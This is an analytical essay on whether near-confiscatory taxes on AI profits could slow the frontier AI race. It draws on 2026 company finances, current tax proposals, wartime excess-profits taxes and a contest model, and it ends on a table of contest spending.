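# Could near-confiscatory taxation slow the race to build frontier AI?

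## What is a near-confiscatory tax, and what would it be meant to slow?

A near-confiscatory tax takes about 80% or more of each additional dollar of the income it applies to. Governments have mostly reserved such rates for emergencies, most famously in the taxes on company profits during the two world wars. A near-confiscatory tax on AI would take most of the profit that companies make from it. Its main purpose would be to slow the race to build the most capable systems by giving companies less to gain from getting there first, with revenue as a secondary benefit.

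An excess-profits tax applies a high rate only to profit above a normal return, meaning the profit that would be ordinary given a company's past earnings or invested capital. Suppose a company makes $10 billion of profit in a year, and the law counts $6 billion of it as a normal return. The government taxes that part at 21%, the present US federal rate on company profits, and the rest at 80%. The company owes $1.26 billion on the first $6 billion and $3.2 billion on the other $4 billion, or $4.46 billion in all. Its average rate, the share of all its profit that goes in tax, is just under 45%, while its marginal rate, the share of the next dollar, is 80%.

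The marginal and average rates affect different decisions. The marginal rate matters when managers are considering a project that would add $1 billion of profit, because the owners would keep $790 million at a rate of 21% but only $200 million at 80%. The average rate matters when they are deciding whether to be in the business at all, or in which country. A headline rate of 80% is a poor guide to the total bill, which also depends heavily on the tax base, meaning what the government taxes. The base could be profit, revenue, shares, computing power or tokens, the small units of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces.

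### Who is racing, and for what

The frontier AI race is the competition among companies and states to be the first to build general AI systems more capable than any that exist. The main American competitors are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) and several Chinese developers also compete. Microsoft and Amazon supply computing power and capital.

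Developers spend their money mostly on computing power, or compute. Some of it serves customers, but the part that matters most for the race is R&D compute, which developers use for experiments and for training new models. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) put OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, which implies that it spent about $21 billion in three months. Anthropic spent $17.5 billion in the same quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Alphabet has listed commitments of $1.08 trillion that stretch past 2031.

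Profit is clearly part of what AI developers hope to win, but it is hard to say how large a part. OpenAI and Anthropic have been cutting prices to gain customers, which gives up profit now, presumably in the hope of more later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's prospectus for investors that its core plan is to have AI speed up AI research, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A developer that believes this has a reason to hurry, and a tax on profit would not obviously remove it.

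Anthropic's legal form complicates things further because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), trustees with no financial stake generally have the authority to choose a majority of the board, and the founders will control 50.1% of the shareholder vote through a special share with no economic rights. An 80% tax would take nothing from that share because it pays no income. To slow such a company, the tax would have to reduce the capital it needs to stay in the race, which it can still do.

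Governments have their own goals in the AI race. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Roll Call that he wanted decisions about AI made in the United States "rather than in China" (*Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026).

### How the tax would have to work

Supporters of using tax to slow AI development argue that developers hurry because investors want to profit from AI products, and that capital markets will not account for the risk of a catastrophe by themselves. If a tax took most of the profit, they argue, the investors who came for it would leave. The people who remained would have other reasons to work on AI, including safety, and should find it easier to agree on a pace. Supporters add that taxation is a familiar tool and that a tax on companies intrudes less on personal liberty than a policed ban on training. The ambitious version of the tax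 has a rate of 80% or more, and a cautious one has a rate of around 20%.

People who make this argument tend to concede that researchers would still want prestige and that developers in other countries would continue their work. They also concede that safety teams at AI companies depend on the same revenue as the rest of the company, and that if a tax holds back today's products, the public may encounter later, stronger systems more suddenly.

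For the tax to slow anything, four things have to happen in order:

1. The tax lowers the reward that investors and managers expect from winning. It can do so only if it reaches the winnings, so the test is whether lawmakers can define AI income and stop companies from relabelling it. The wartime taxes are the closest record of companies under rates this high.
2. Investors then supply less money. Economists have measured how far investment falls when tax rates rise, though mostly at much lower rates.
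3. Developers buy less R&D compute. The theory of contests bears on this, because it predicts when a smaller prize makes rivals spend less to win it, and so do studies of how research spending responds to tax.
4. Capabilities advance more slowly. This fails if the work merely moves to another country, so the evidence on the mobility of researchers and investment is the test, along with a comparison against taxes or caps that fall on compute directly.

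All of this presupposes a law that passes before the race is over and that investors expect to last.

The companies' current finances give some idea of where a near-confiscatory tax would affect them. OpenAI depends on investors' money. It is raising a new round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and has completed a first instalment of $11 billion, roughly what it lost in one quarter. A company without profits can be worth that much only because investors expect profits later, so a tax on future profits would affect its fundraising today.

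Suppose a flat 80% tax with no exemption replaced the 21% one, and nothing else changed. Owners would keep 20 cents of each future dollar instead of 79, and the same company would be worth about $316 billion. To raise $11 billion, it would have to sell about 3.5% of itself instead of 0.9%. This assumes a full loss offset, meaning the company gets tax relief for its early losses at the same 80% rate. Without one, its value would fall further. Capital would become about four times as expensive, but the present owners could still give up 3.5% of the company. We can't tell from this arithmetic whether the tax would cut spending or only make those owners poorer.

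Anthropic has less need of new investors in the short run. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A new tax on profit would not take back that money or cancel Anthropic's existing contracts for compute. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) lists seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic must pay 70%, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. These contracts secure hardware for some years, but they would leave Anthropic in serious trouble if investors later turned away. On balance, a tax looks likely to act slowly at first, and mostly on contracts that developers have yet to sign.

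### Who would pay

If the government charged the tax today, the specialist developers would owe little or nothing. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University policy paper, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Anthropic has also warned investors that it expects its losses to continue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

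Anthropic, though, is close enough to breaking even that whether it counts as profitable depends on the measure. In the third quarter it had a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. Its operating loss was $567 million. On its own adjusted measure, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, it made a profit of 15% of revenue, or about $2.5 billion. Even on that adjusted profit, an 80% tax would come to about $2 billion, which is small compared with the cash it holds.

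Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the swing to a loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented on short contracts and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. So a developer near break-even can wipe out its taxable profit by buying more compute. An 80% tax on profit would give it a strong reason to do this, and so would work against slowing the race, because each dollar of deductible spending would cost the owners only 20 cents.

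For large technology companies, it is not obvious which profit an "AI tax" should fall on. Alphabet made $40.58 billion of operating income in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is more than three and a half times what OpenAI lost over the same months. Alphabet's cloud business, which rents out computing power and has grown fast on demand for AI, made $11.12 billion of this. The other $29 billion or so came chiefly from search and advertising. If the tax covered only AI profit, Alphabet could still pay for its AI research out of search. Taxing all its profit would reach that money, but would also make the tax a tax on search. Search profit may itself depend partly on AI, since Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits AI with driving the growth in search queries.

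Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also fund AI from profitable businesses, and all four pay well below the 21% federal rate. Ramzanali takes these figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group:

| Company | Effective federal income tax rate | Federal tax breaks in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 7.9% | $18.4 billion |
| Microsoft | 2.4% | $18.7 billion |
| Amazon | 1.4% | $17.4 billion |
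| Meta | 3.6% | $13.7 billion |

American tax law currently makes the AI build-out cheaper, partly by letting companies deduct the cost of new equipment early. Deducting the full cost in the year of purchase is called expensing. Many states also exempt data centres from sales tax. A government that wanted to slow the race could start by withdrawing these tax breaks.

Specialists and giants are less separate than the accounts suggest. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to put a combined $26 billion into its stock market listing, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Anthropic has committed to buy about $121 billion of cloud services from Google. Some of Anthropic's costs are therefore Google's revenue, and a tax on specialist developers alone would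 miss the profit Google makes on it.

### Revenue, sharing or slowing

People who want to tax AI have different goals. Some want revenue, usually to help workers who lose their jobs. Others want the public to share in the gains, for instance by owning part of the companies. A few want to slow development. An ITEP policy brief sorts the options into fairer distribution, the correction of specific harms and a public stake. Slowing the race would fit only under correcting harms, and only if one considers the race itself a harm.

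Almost all of the American proposals of 2026 fall under revenue and sharing. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) surveyed many of them, and Roll Call covered others.

| Who proposed it | The charge | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives Casar, Jacobs and Foushee | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever brings in more, with higher rates if unemployment rises above 5% | Job creation |
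| Senator Wyden | A new excise tax, and smaller tax benefits for new data centres | Affected communities and workers |
| Senator Warren | An excise tax on the energy that data centres use | Health care, jobs and other public spending |
| Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator | A tax on tokens in commercial use | Apprenticeships |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 3% of revenue from the use of models | Redistribution |
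| Senator Sanders | A one-time 50% tax, payable in shares | A public fund that makes payments to Americans |

Most of these are low-rate revenue measures, and none is near-confiscatory. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* identifies the bill from Casar and colleagues as the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. At its starting rate, the bill would take at most $300 million from OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, compared with the company's loss of $10.9 billion. Unlike an 80% profits tax, it would collect something from a company with no profit.

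Sanders's bill has by far the highest rate. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, it would apply to companies with more than $200 million of receipts from AI. But it would take half of a company's shares once, instead of most of its profit every year. Existing owners would lose half of their stake, while anyone who invested afterwards and believed that the levy would not return would face no extra tax. The bill would therefore do more to share the gains from AI than to discourage companies from pursuing them.

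Slowing AI comes up mostly as an objection to taxing it. Rounds objected that "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes taxes on compute, notes in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that some advocates want such a tax to slow AI's rise. None of the lawmakers in the table gives that as the purpose.

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, a post for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel argue that a tax which sharply cuts the use of AI also shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down. This seems right as a tendency, though the conflict is a matter of degree. If AI profit were $100 billion, a 3% tax that changed nothing would raise $3 billion. An 80% tax would raise $40 billion if it halved the profit, and $4 billion if it shrank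 the profit by 95%. A tax could therefore both discourage AI and raise substantial revenue across a wide range between the extremes. A shrinking base also doesn't prove that AI is slowing, since companies may have relabelled profit or booked it abroad while continuing their research.

Gordon and Patel also write that a tax on a true windfall leaves the investment behind it intact, which is a problem for the near-confiscatory idea. If AI profits were pure luck, the government could take 80% of them without slowing the race. But the $1.25 trillion valuation of a company with no profits suggests that investors have been counting on future profits for some time, and to that extent the tax would affect their decisions. Gordon and Patel also warn that substantial revenue from such a tax may be years away. People who want the tax both to slow the race and to fund safety research might therefore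 wait years for the money, and the more the tax slowed the race, the less it would raise.

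## What did the excess-profits taxes of the two world wars do?

Denmark and Sweden introduced the first excess-profits taxes in 1915. Both were neutral, and some of their merchants were making fortunes from German demand for butter and iron, according to Billings and Oats's *Innovation and pragmatism in tax design*. Douglas's *Excess Profits Taxation and the Taxpayer* counts seventeen countries that had such a tax within a year. All of them dropped it after the war. The governments needed money and a response to public anger at people profiting from the war. They did not want companies to produce less, so the wartime taxes are an awkward precedent for a tax meant to slow an industry down.

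### Rates, yields and end dates

In March 1917, the US Congress began with a low tax of 8% on company profits above an exemption. The exemption was $5,000 plus 8% of the company's invested capital, broadly the money its owners had paid in and the profits they had left in the business. By October the country was at war, and Congress introduced rates that rose from 20% to 60% as profit increased relative to invested capital.

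Rates peaked on income earned in 1918, but accounts differ on the top rate. *Excess Profits Taxation* (Leibowitz and Zaritsky, 1974), a history for Congress, gives 100%. *Tapering off of Excess Profits Taxation after World War I* (1945), a Federal Reserve staff memo, gives 80%, and the Revenue Act of 1918 supports that figure. Under the act, a company owed 30% on excess profit up to a fifth of its invested capital and 65% on anything beyond that. If that came to less than 80% of its profit above a separate prewar standard, a war-profits tax made up the difference. Congress let the war-profits tax lapse for 1919, cut the other two rates to 20% and 40%, and repealed the excess-profits tax from the start of 1922.

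Companies owed $2.5 billion in excess-profits and war-profits tax on their 1918 income, nearly four times their ordinary income tax. Over the five years, they owed about $6.9 billion. Arthur Ballantine, a former Treasury official, calculated in 1931 that wartime taxes, mainly these, had taken about 70% of the increase in average profits compared with the years just before the war. Owners kept the other 30% or so, so the taxes fell well short of confiscating the increase.

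Britain had acted sooner. In July 1915 the government began taking all the profit munitions firms made above 120% of a prewar standard, as part of a bargain in which trade union leaders agreed to recommend that their members suspend the right to strike. The Excess Profits Duty followed in December and covered most other trade and manufacturing, though not farming or the professions. It started at 50%, rose to 80% in 1917 and ended in 1921. Late in the war it raised almost as much as the income tax, and Billings and Oats judge it "surprisingly successful". In the next war Britain taxed arms makers' excess profits at 60% from early 1939, extended the tax to all companies that autumn, and raised the rate to 100% in 1940.

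The second American tax began in October 1940 with rates of 25% to 50%. By 1942 the rate was 90%, and Congress raised it to 95% for 1944. But a company's income tax and excess-profits tax together could not exceed 80% of its income, and the government promised to refund 10% of the excess-profits tax after the war. Keith and Brown, two Treasury tax economists, estimated in *The Impact and Burden of Wartime Corporation Taxes* that the tax would raise $7.7 billion on 1942 profits, two thirds of all the tax that corporations owed. In *The Revenue Bill of 1943*, the Senate Finance Committee expected the 95% rate to raise $11.5 billion a year before refunds. The tax lapsed at the end of 1945.

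Congress revived the excess-profits tax for the Korean War, at 30% on top of a 47% income tax, or 77% in all, as the Senate Finance Committee's *Excess Profits Tax Act of 1950* (1950) explains. It ran from July 1950 to 1 January 1954, after the president asked in 1953 to extend it by six months.

American companies therefore faced marginal rates of 80% or more on their income from five years, 1918 and 1942 to 1945. In each of those years, managers had good reason to expect lower rates once the fighting stopped.

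### Measuring normal profit

Lawmakers set normal profit either from a company's past earnings, usually an average of several prewar years, or as a percentage of its invested capital. From 1940, American companies with a prewar record could use whichever method gave them the lower tax. Shoup's *The Concept of Excess Profits under the Revenue Acts of 1940-42* gives an early count of returns for 1941, in which 18,760 companies used past earnings and 18,337 used invested capital. The companies using past earnings had about twice as much excess profit in total.

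The choice of method largely decided who paid. A company with a profitable monopoly in 1938 could keep earning the same profit free of the extra tax, because past earnings set its standard. Railways had earned little before the war but owned a lot of capital, which, Keith and Brown point out, kept their tax rates low even as their earnings rose sharply. A young company with few assets and no earnings record could exempt little of its profit under either method.

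Suppose a company earned an average of $1 million a year from 1936 to 1939 and $3 million in 1944, the first year of the 95% rate. Congress let it treat 95% of its old average, or $950,000, as normal profit and exempted another $10,000, so $2.04 million counted as excess. The company owed ordinary income tax, at 40%, on the rest. A second company, founded in 1941 with $2 million from shareholders, also made $3 million in 1944. It had no prewar earnings, so it had to use the capital method, which set normal profit at 8% of capital. To encourage expansion, Congress counted new capital at 125% of its value, which gave the second company a normal profit of $200,000.

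| | Prewar company | Company founded in 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in 1944 | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Normal profit plus the $10,000 exemption | $960,000 | $210,000 |
| Excess profit | $2,040,000 | $2,790,000 |
| Excess-profits tax at 95% | $1,938,000 | $2,650,500 |
| Ordinary income tax at 40% | $384,000 | $84,000 |
| Total before the ceiling | $2,322,000 | $2,734,500 |
| Total after the 80% ceiling | $2,322,000 | $2,400,000 |
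| 10% refund of excess-profits tax | $193,800 | $231,600 |
| Final tax | $2,128,200 | $2,168,400 |
| Final tax as a share of profit | 70.9% | 72.3% |

The prewar company had tripled its profit and kept 14.5 cents of each extra dollar, counting the refund. In 1943, with the rate at 90% and the exemption at $5,000, its final bill would have been about $90,000 lower. The 80% ceiling did not affect its bill in either year.

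The ceiling did help the younger company. A company at the ceiling owed 80 cents on another dollar of profit instead of 95. After the refund, it owed 72 cents instead of 85.5. So, oddly, the companies whose profits most exceeded their exemptions faced a lower marginal rate than others paying the same tax.

Fast-growing companies complained anyway. Groves asked in *An Appraisal of the Excess Profits Tax from a Fiscal Standpoint* why Congress should assume that a developing company owed its success to the war, while a declining company that the war had rescued escaped the tax. When the tax came back in 1950, Time reported that the television manufacturer Allen Du Mont had gathered representatives of 62 companies whose profits had doubled since 1946 to campaign against any tax that would treat recent growth as excess. The Act that Congress passed did make concessions to rapid growth. It charged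 new companies much less than 30% for their first five years and gave special relief to new industries, including television broadcasting.

### Fights over capital and hardship

Invested capital was hard to define from the start. Under the act of March 1917, lawyers could not be sure whether it included goodwill, the value of a company's name and customers beyond its physical assets. The Tax Foundation (1940), a research group, objected that only tangible assets received full credit. A company that had built its reputation through decades of steady earnings, and whose share price reflected that reputation, could not count its value unless it had recorded it in its books.

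Congress mainly defined invested capital as what owners had paid into a company over its life plus the profits they had left in it. Groves thought this was probably the best definition available, but accountants had to go back to old records that everyone had considered closed. Cases about invested capital under the 1918 Act were still pending when Congress took up the tax again in 1940. British judges heard the last of more than 170 appeals over the Excess Profits Duty in 1935, fourteen years after the duty ended.

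Past earnings caused a different sort of dispute because many companies could argue that their prewar years had been abnormal. Section 722 of the American tax code let such a company claim a hypothetical normal profit. Shoup collected some of the cases that officials had in mind:

- A distiller had opened in 1935 and spent most of the base years waiting for its whisky to age.
- A snuff maker had switched to cigars and needed several years to find buyers.
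- A company had started a delivery route for peanuts and potato chips in 1938, and might "be deemed to have commenced business in 1936".

For each of these, an official had to estimate what the company would have earned in hypothetical years. Shoup wondered whether officials should also estimate how its competitors would have responded. Companies brought thousands of appeals, and Leibowitz and Zaritsky single out Section 722 as the most troublesome part of the wartime acts.

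By 1950 the Senate Finance Committee had come to much the same view. It found that each claim had become a research project, that the answers were largely subjective, and that the delays hurt companies without the time or money to pursue their claims. It proposed replacing discretion with formulas in the Korean War tax. The Treasury would sort American businesses into 64 industries and publish the average return on assets in each. A company with an abnormal year could substitute its industry's return for its own.

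The wartime law also had a provision directly relevant to technology companies. A company that sold property arising from more than a year of research and development could ask to assign some of the income to earlier years, when the tax did not apply or the company had unused exemption. The committee called this "a potential loophole of major dimensions" and dropped the provision because it saw no way to limit it to deserving cases without again giving officials wide discretion.

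Shoup blamed much of this trouble on high rates. He argued that a company can tolerate slightly worse treatment than its competitor when the rate is moderate, but at 90% or 100%, an error in measuring its normal profit might ruin it. Lawmakers then have to offer relief case by case, and the law becomes a collection of exceptions. Josiah Stamp, who designed the British duty, had made a similar point by comparison with a photographic negative, whose defects hardly matter until someone enlarges it.

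The Tax Foundation, which opposed the tax, went further and argued in *Financing Defense* that neither past earnings nor capital could measure normal profit at all, because companies differ too much. That seems too strong, since both world-war taxes raised a great deal of money. But collecting the taxes took a large staff. Mehrotra (2010), in *Lawyers, Guns & Public Monies*, writes that running the first American tax system of this kind demanded "an unprecedented amount of bureaucratic capacity", including lawyers from leading corporate firms. Ballantine recalled that there were long delays and many extra assessments and refunds, but that the Treasury got the money it expected.

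### Waste, advertising and weak incentives

In his annual report for 1919, Treasury Secretary Carter Glass wrote that the first American tax "encourages wasteful expenditure", rewards companies for piling up capital, discourages new ventures and protects old monopolies. He was objecting to the version that measured profit against capital, which he distinguished from a tax on war profits. Douglas quotes several similar verdicts, but he worked for the National Association of Manufacturers, and some of the witnesses he quotes were more cautious. T. S. Adams, a Yale professor who had chaired the government's advisory tax board, called the tax "wonderfully productive" and said that people who had studied it in thousands of cases would hesitate to condemn it, though he also thought it was not worth keeping for its own sake.

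To show how the tax could encourage waste, Keith and Brown calculated that a dollar of advertising cost a company 81 cents after tax savings in 1939, but only 19 cents in 1942 if the company was in the excess-profits bracket. A manager who doubted that an advertisement was worth 81 cents might easily decide it was worth 19, especially if the benefits would arrive after the war, when tax rates would be lower. Keith and Brown expected companies to spend more freely on executive salaries, lawyers' fees and repairs for the same reason, though they noted that many firms were in fact neglecting their maintenance.

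There is some evidence that companies acted on this. Groves reports that advertising rose substantially in both wars, while the government wanted people to buy less. Much of it was goodwill advertising, meant to keep a brand in the public's mind until peace returned. He gives no figures, and a company that had stopped making cars to make tanks had reason to remind people of its name whatever the tax rate. But the rise is consistent with a response to the tax, and it worried Groves enough that he suggested rationing advertisements.

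British economists were more alarmed. In *The Taxation of War Wealth* (1941), which Groves quotes, J. R. Hicks, U. K. Hicks and L. Rostas accepted that a government could safely weaken the profit motive in wartime, up to a point. But they thought a 100% tax like Britain's was "beyond all question very dangerous indeed", partly because it was temporary. Anything a company did for the sake of future profits, they argued, "stands a good chance of evading the tax".

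Keith and Brown doubted that the damage was as large as critics feared. A company that expected to compete again after the war had to keep its factories efficient, so a temporary tax, even at 100%, might change decisions less than people supposed. Managers of large companies were often not the owners, and insofar as their pay depended on profit, profit before tax was the better measure of their performance. A dollar of advertising could also end up costing the company more than 19 cents. If the company later fell below its normal profit, it could carry its unused exemption back to the war years and recover tax, which would raise the cost to 60 cents. They concluded that nobody could yet say what the tax had done to costs, and that wartime controls had kept the effect small.

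### Did companies invest less?

It is hard to say how the taxes affected investment, because the wars changed so much else. *Financing investment spikes in the years surrounding World War I* (2018) found that American firms sharply increased their spending on plant and working capital to meet wartime demand while the First World War excess-profits tax was in force. The tax favoured companies that raised money by selling shares, since this added to their invested capital, yet those that needed outside money mostly borrowed. The tax did not prevent an investment boom, but this kind of comparison cannot show whether it made the boom smaller.

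Firms in the occupied Netherlands also turned to debt after the Nazi regime introduced a 55% profit tax. Fliers, de Jong and van Stiphout-Kramer (2024) estimate that the new tax regime cost investors at least 300 million guilders, about 5% of Dutch national income in 1940. Because interest was deductible, the tax lowered the after-tax cost of borrowing, and companies borrowed more to shelter their profits. Firms with more debt invested more after the war. A 55% rate is well short of confiscatory, and the indebted firms may have differed from the others in ways that also made them invest. But the study identifies a way that a heavy profits tax can leave investment intact, or even increase it, as long as companies can borrow and deduct the interest.

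The best wartime evidence that an excess-profits tax can slow expansion concerns small and growing companies. The government might ask a firm to triple its output. If the firm sold new shares to pay for this, Keith and Brown explain, the tax generally exempted a return of only 8% on the new money. That did not compensate investors for the risk that the firm would have no customers after the war. The firm could not grow out of its own profits either, because the tax took most of them. It had to expand more slowly than the government wanted or turn to the government for finance. Small businessmen told Keith and Brown that this was holding up war production, and the two economists accepted that it threatened output "at some points". The businessmen had an interest in lower taxes, but the mechanism is plausible, and it restricts the supply of capital, as an AI tax is supposed to do.

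Mine owners had a different reason to hold back. They might pay much less tax on their profits if they left ore in the ground until after the war. Congress recognized this risk, so it exempted the profits from twelve strategic minerals and gave tax relief to mines that were using up their reserves quickly.

Corporations as a whole kept more profit after tax than they had in peacetime. By Keith and Brown's figures, profits before tax rose from $5.3 billion in 1939 to an estimated $19 billion in 1942. Taxes took about three quarters of the increase, close to Ballantine's 70% for the earlier war, and profits after tax still rose from $4.0 billion to $7.4 billion. Even so, after-tax income fell by more than a quarter in a single year at two fifths of 373 large industrial firms. Shareholders also bore part of the tax, since companies paid about $4.2 billion in dividends in 1942, less than the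 $4.65 billion that past behaviour would have suggested. But the typical owner was sharing in a boom, so this experience is a poor guide to what investors do when a tax leaves them worse off than before.

Dugan and Zubrow (1954), in *The Influence of the Excess Profits Tax on Business Decisions to Invest*, examined whether the Korean War tax affected investment. They began by noting that business leaders and many tax experts had condemned it as one of the worst taxes Congress could have chosen. The condemnation shows how much companies disliked paying the tax, but not whether they built fewer factories because of it. Congress had also tried to avoid that result, since the Senate Finance Committee wanted a tax that would not "interfere unduly" with the normal growth of industry.

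### Why production rose anyway

By 1942 the US government was buying more than half of the country's current output. Aircraft manufacturers could count on a market, so they did not need the hope of a large profit to justify the risk.

The government also supplied much of the money. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, made loans against war contracts, and the armed forces paid contractors in advance and guaranteed their bank loans. Douglas, who had good reason to stress industry's own spending, wrote that banks and the government supplied the bulk of the funds for war production. This funding offset much of the tax's harm to growing firms, though evidently not all of it.

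Faster tax write-offs gave companies a further incentive to invest in plant and equipment. According to Muresianu, in *How World War II Reshaped US Taxation*, William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, came to Washington in 1940 to organise rearmament and made faster write-offs for defence plant one of his priorities. The House Ways and Means Committee and Senate Finance Committee's *Excess Profits Taxation, 1940* (1940) records joint hearings on the excess-profits tax, faster write-offs, and suspending older limits on the profit companies could make from warships and military aircraft. For arms makers, the package replaced a cap on profits with a tax on them and a generous deduction for plant.

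Under the law that resulted, a company could deduct the cost of an emergency plant over five years. A company that built a $10 million plant could deduct $2 million a year. If it had enough excess profit to deduct from, at a 90% rate it would have saved 81 cents of tax on each dollar deducted, after allowing for the refund, or $8.1 million in total. Its owners would have paid $1.9 million for a plant they could still use after the war. High rates and fast write-offs together came close to a public subsidy for building factories. Muresianu adds that once the country was fully at war, direct government support mattered more than the write-offs.

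The government also controlled prices, salaries and scarce materials. It could send steel and workers to the firms that used them best, regardless of their after-tax profits. The Office of Price Administration, which set most consumer prices, said it had felt "impelled to err in the direction of laxity" because production mattered so much. Some of the tax may therefore have come back to companies as higher prices.

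Groves also thought patriotism partly replaced the profit motive, and described it as a mixture of self-interest and altruism. Businessmen often said they would do their best for the war whether or not they made a profit. Groves thought it naive to believe them all, but some of their conduct was consistent with what they said. In March 1942 the National Association of Manufacturers proposed a 90% excess-profits tax, before the Treasury had asked for a rate that high. Groves expected patriotism to fade even before victory, and thought tax rates should come down as it faded.

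### How much of this carries over to AI?

The wartime taxes are weak evidence on whether a near-confiscatory tax would slow AI development, because governments took care to protect production when they designed them. Governments exempted strategic minerals, gave extra credit for new capital, capped the total tax bill and paid for much of the investment themselves. Output rose under these conditions, but we can infer little from that about what would happen without them. A government that wanted to slow AI development would probably have to leave out most of these protections, and companies would press for every one of them.

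Frontier developers resemble wartime manufacturers in having motives besides profit and in being able to write off equipment quickly, but their funding is very different. OpenAI depends on private investors who hope for profit, which makes it more like the small contractor of 1942 who could not raise working capital than like General Motors. The tax seems to have held such contractors back, and federal loans then rescued many of them. If a government taxed AI heavily and did not lend to developers or buy from them, the effect on investment could well be larger than any in the wartime record. But a government worried about China might provide that support, and the tax would then mostly change who paid for the race.

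The evidence on waste applies better to AI, and it is discouraging. Goodwill advertising was deductible, and its rewards would come later, when owners hoped to pay less tax on them. Much R&D compute is very similar. A developer that thought an 80% tax would last only a few years would have reason to spend its taxable profit on training runs now and collect the benefit afterwards. Hicks, Hicks and Rostas feared similar behaviour from British companies. Much of the wartime waste harmed only the Treasury, but extra training runs would speed up the race.

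Both methods of measuring normal profit would also cause problems. A past-earnings standard would exempt Alphabet's present search profit from the extra tax but count almost all of a young developer's profit as excess. An invested-capital standard would reward developers for raising more money. At 5%, the lowest of the 1944 rates, the $81.3 billion from Anthropic's stock market listing would by itself exempt about $4 billion of profit a year. Anthropic could spend all the money on compute, run up losses, and keep the exemption, because under the wartime rules losses did not reduce the capital owners had paid in.

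A legislature could avoid both problems by not exempting normal profit, as in a flat 80% tax on AI income. It would then have to decide how to tax a developer that had spent years training models before it had much to sell, a position similar to that of the distiller whose whisky was still in the barrel. The developer's lawyers would presumably argue, with some justification, that its early losses were part of the cost of its later profits, and that taxing one good year at 80% was unjust.

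## When does taxing the winnings make companies race less?

A tax on winnings slows a race if it reduces what a company can win more than it reduces the cost of competing. A profits tax usually reduces both, because companies can deduct much of what they spend. The tax treatment of a developer's early losses therefore matters about as much as the headline rate.

### A contest for a fixed prize

Economists often model races as Tullock contests, in which several companies spend money competing for a prize that only one can win. In the simplest version, a company's chance of winning is its share of the total spending, so a company that accounts for 30% of the spending has a 30% chance.

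Suppose n equal companies compete for a prize and each spends x. The winner gets money, M, which the government can tax, and benefits it can't tax, such as power, prestige, a mission fulfilled or a country's security. N is the amount a company would pay for all the untaxable benefits.

Each company keeps spending until another dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of extra chance. When all the companies spend x, another dollar raises a company's chance by (n−1)/(n²x). Multiplying this by the prize and setting the result equal to 1 gives:

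x = (n−1)(M+N)/n²

If, for example, there are four companies, M is $90 billion and N is $10 billion, each company spends $18.75 billion. Together they spend $75 billion competing for a prize worth $100 billion. Each company's one-in-four chance of winning is worth $25 billion, so it expects to gain $6.25 billion. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a general formula for such contests that produces the same gain.

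Now the government taxes M at a rate t. What happens next depends on the relief that companies get for their spending.

**No relief.** Companies bear the full cost of competing, and the prize shrinks to (1−t)M + N. Each spends (n−1)[(1−t)M+N]/n².

If companies can deduct all their spending and the government pays losers a refund, a dollar of spending costs a company only 1−t dollars, where t is the tax rate. Each of the n companies then spends (n−1)[M+N/(1−t)]/n². A higher tax rate leaves the money term, M, unchanged and raises the untaxed term, N/(1−t), so companies spend more.

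**Relief for the winner only.** The winner deducts its spending from its taxable winnings, and the losers get no relief. Another dollar of spending has a 1/n chance of earning relief of t. It also raises the company's chance of getting relief on the dollars it has already spent. Together these effects are worth t(2n−1)/n², so each company spends what it would without relief, divided by 1 − t(2n−1)/n².

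At a rate of 90%, the four companies would behave as follows:

| Tax treatment | Each company spends | Change | All four spend | Government collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 18.75 | – | 75 | 0 |
| 90% tax, no relief | 3.6 | −81% | 14.3 | 81 |
| 90% tax, relief for the winner only | 5.9 | −69% | 23.5 | 75.7 |
| 90% tax, relief for everyone | 35.6 | +90% | 142.5 | −47.3 |

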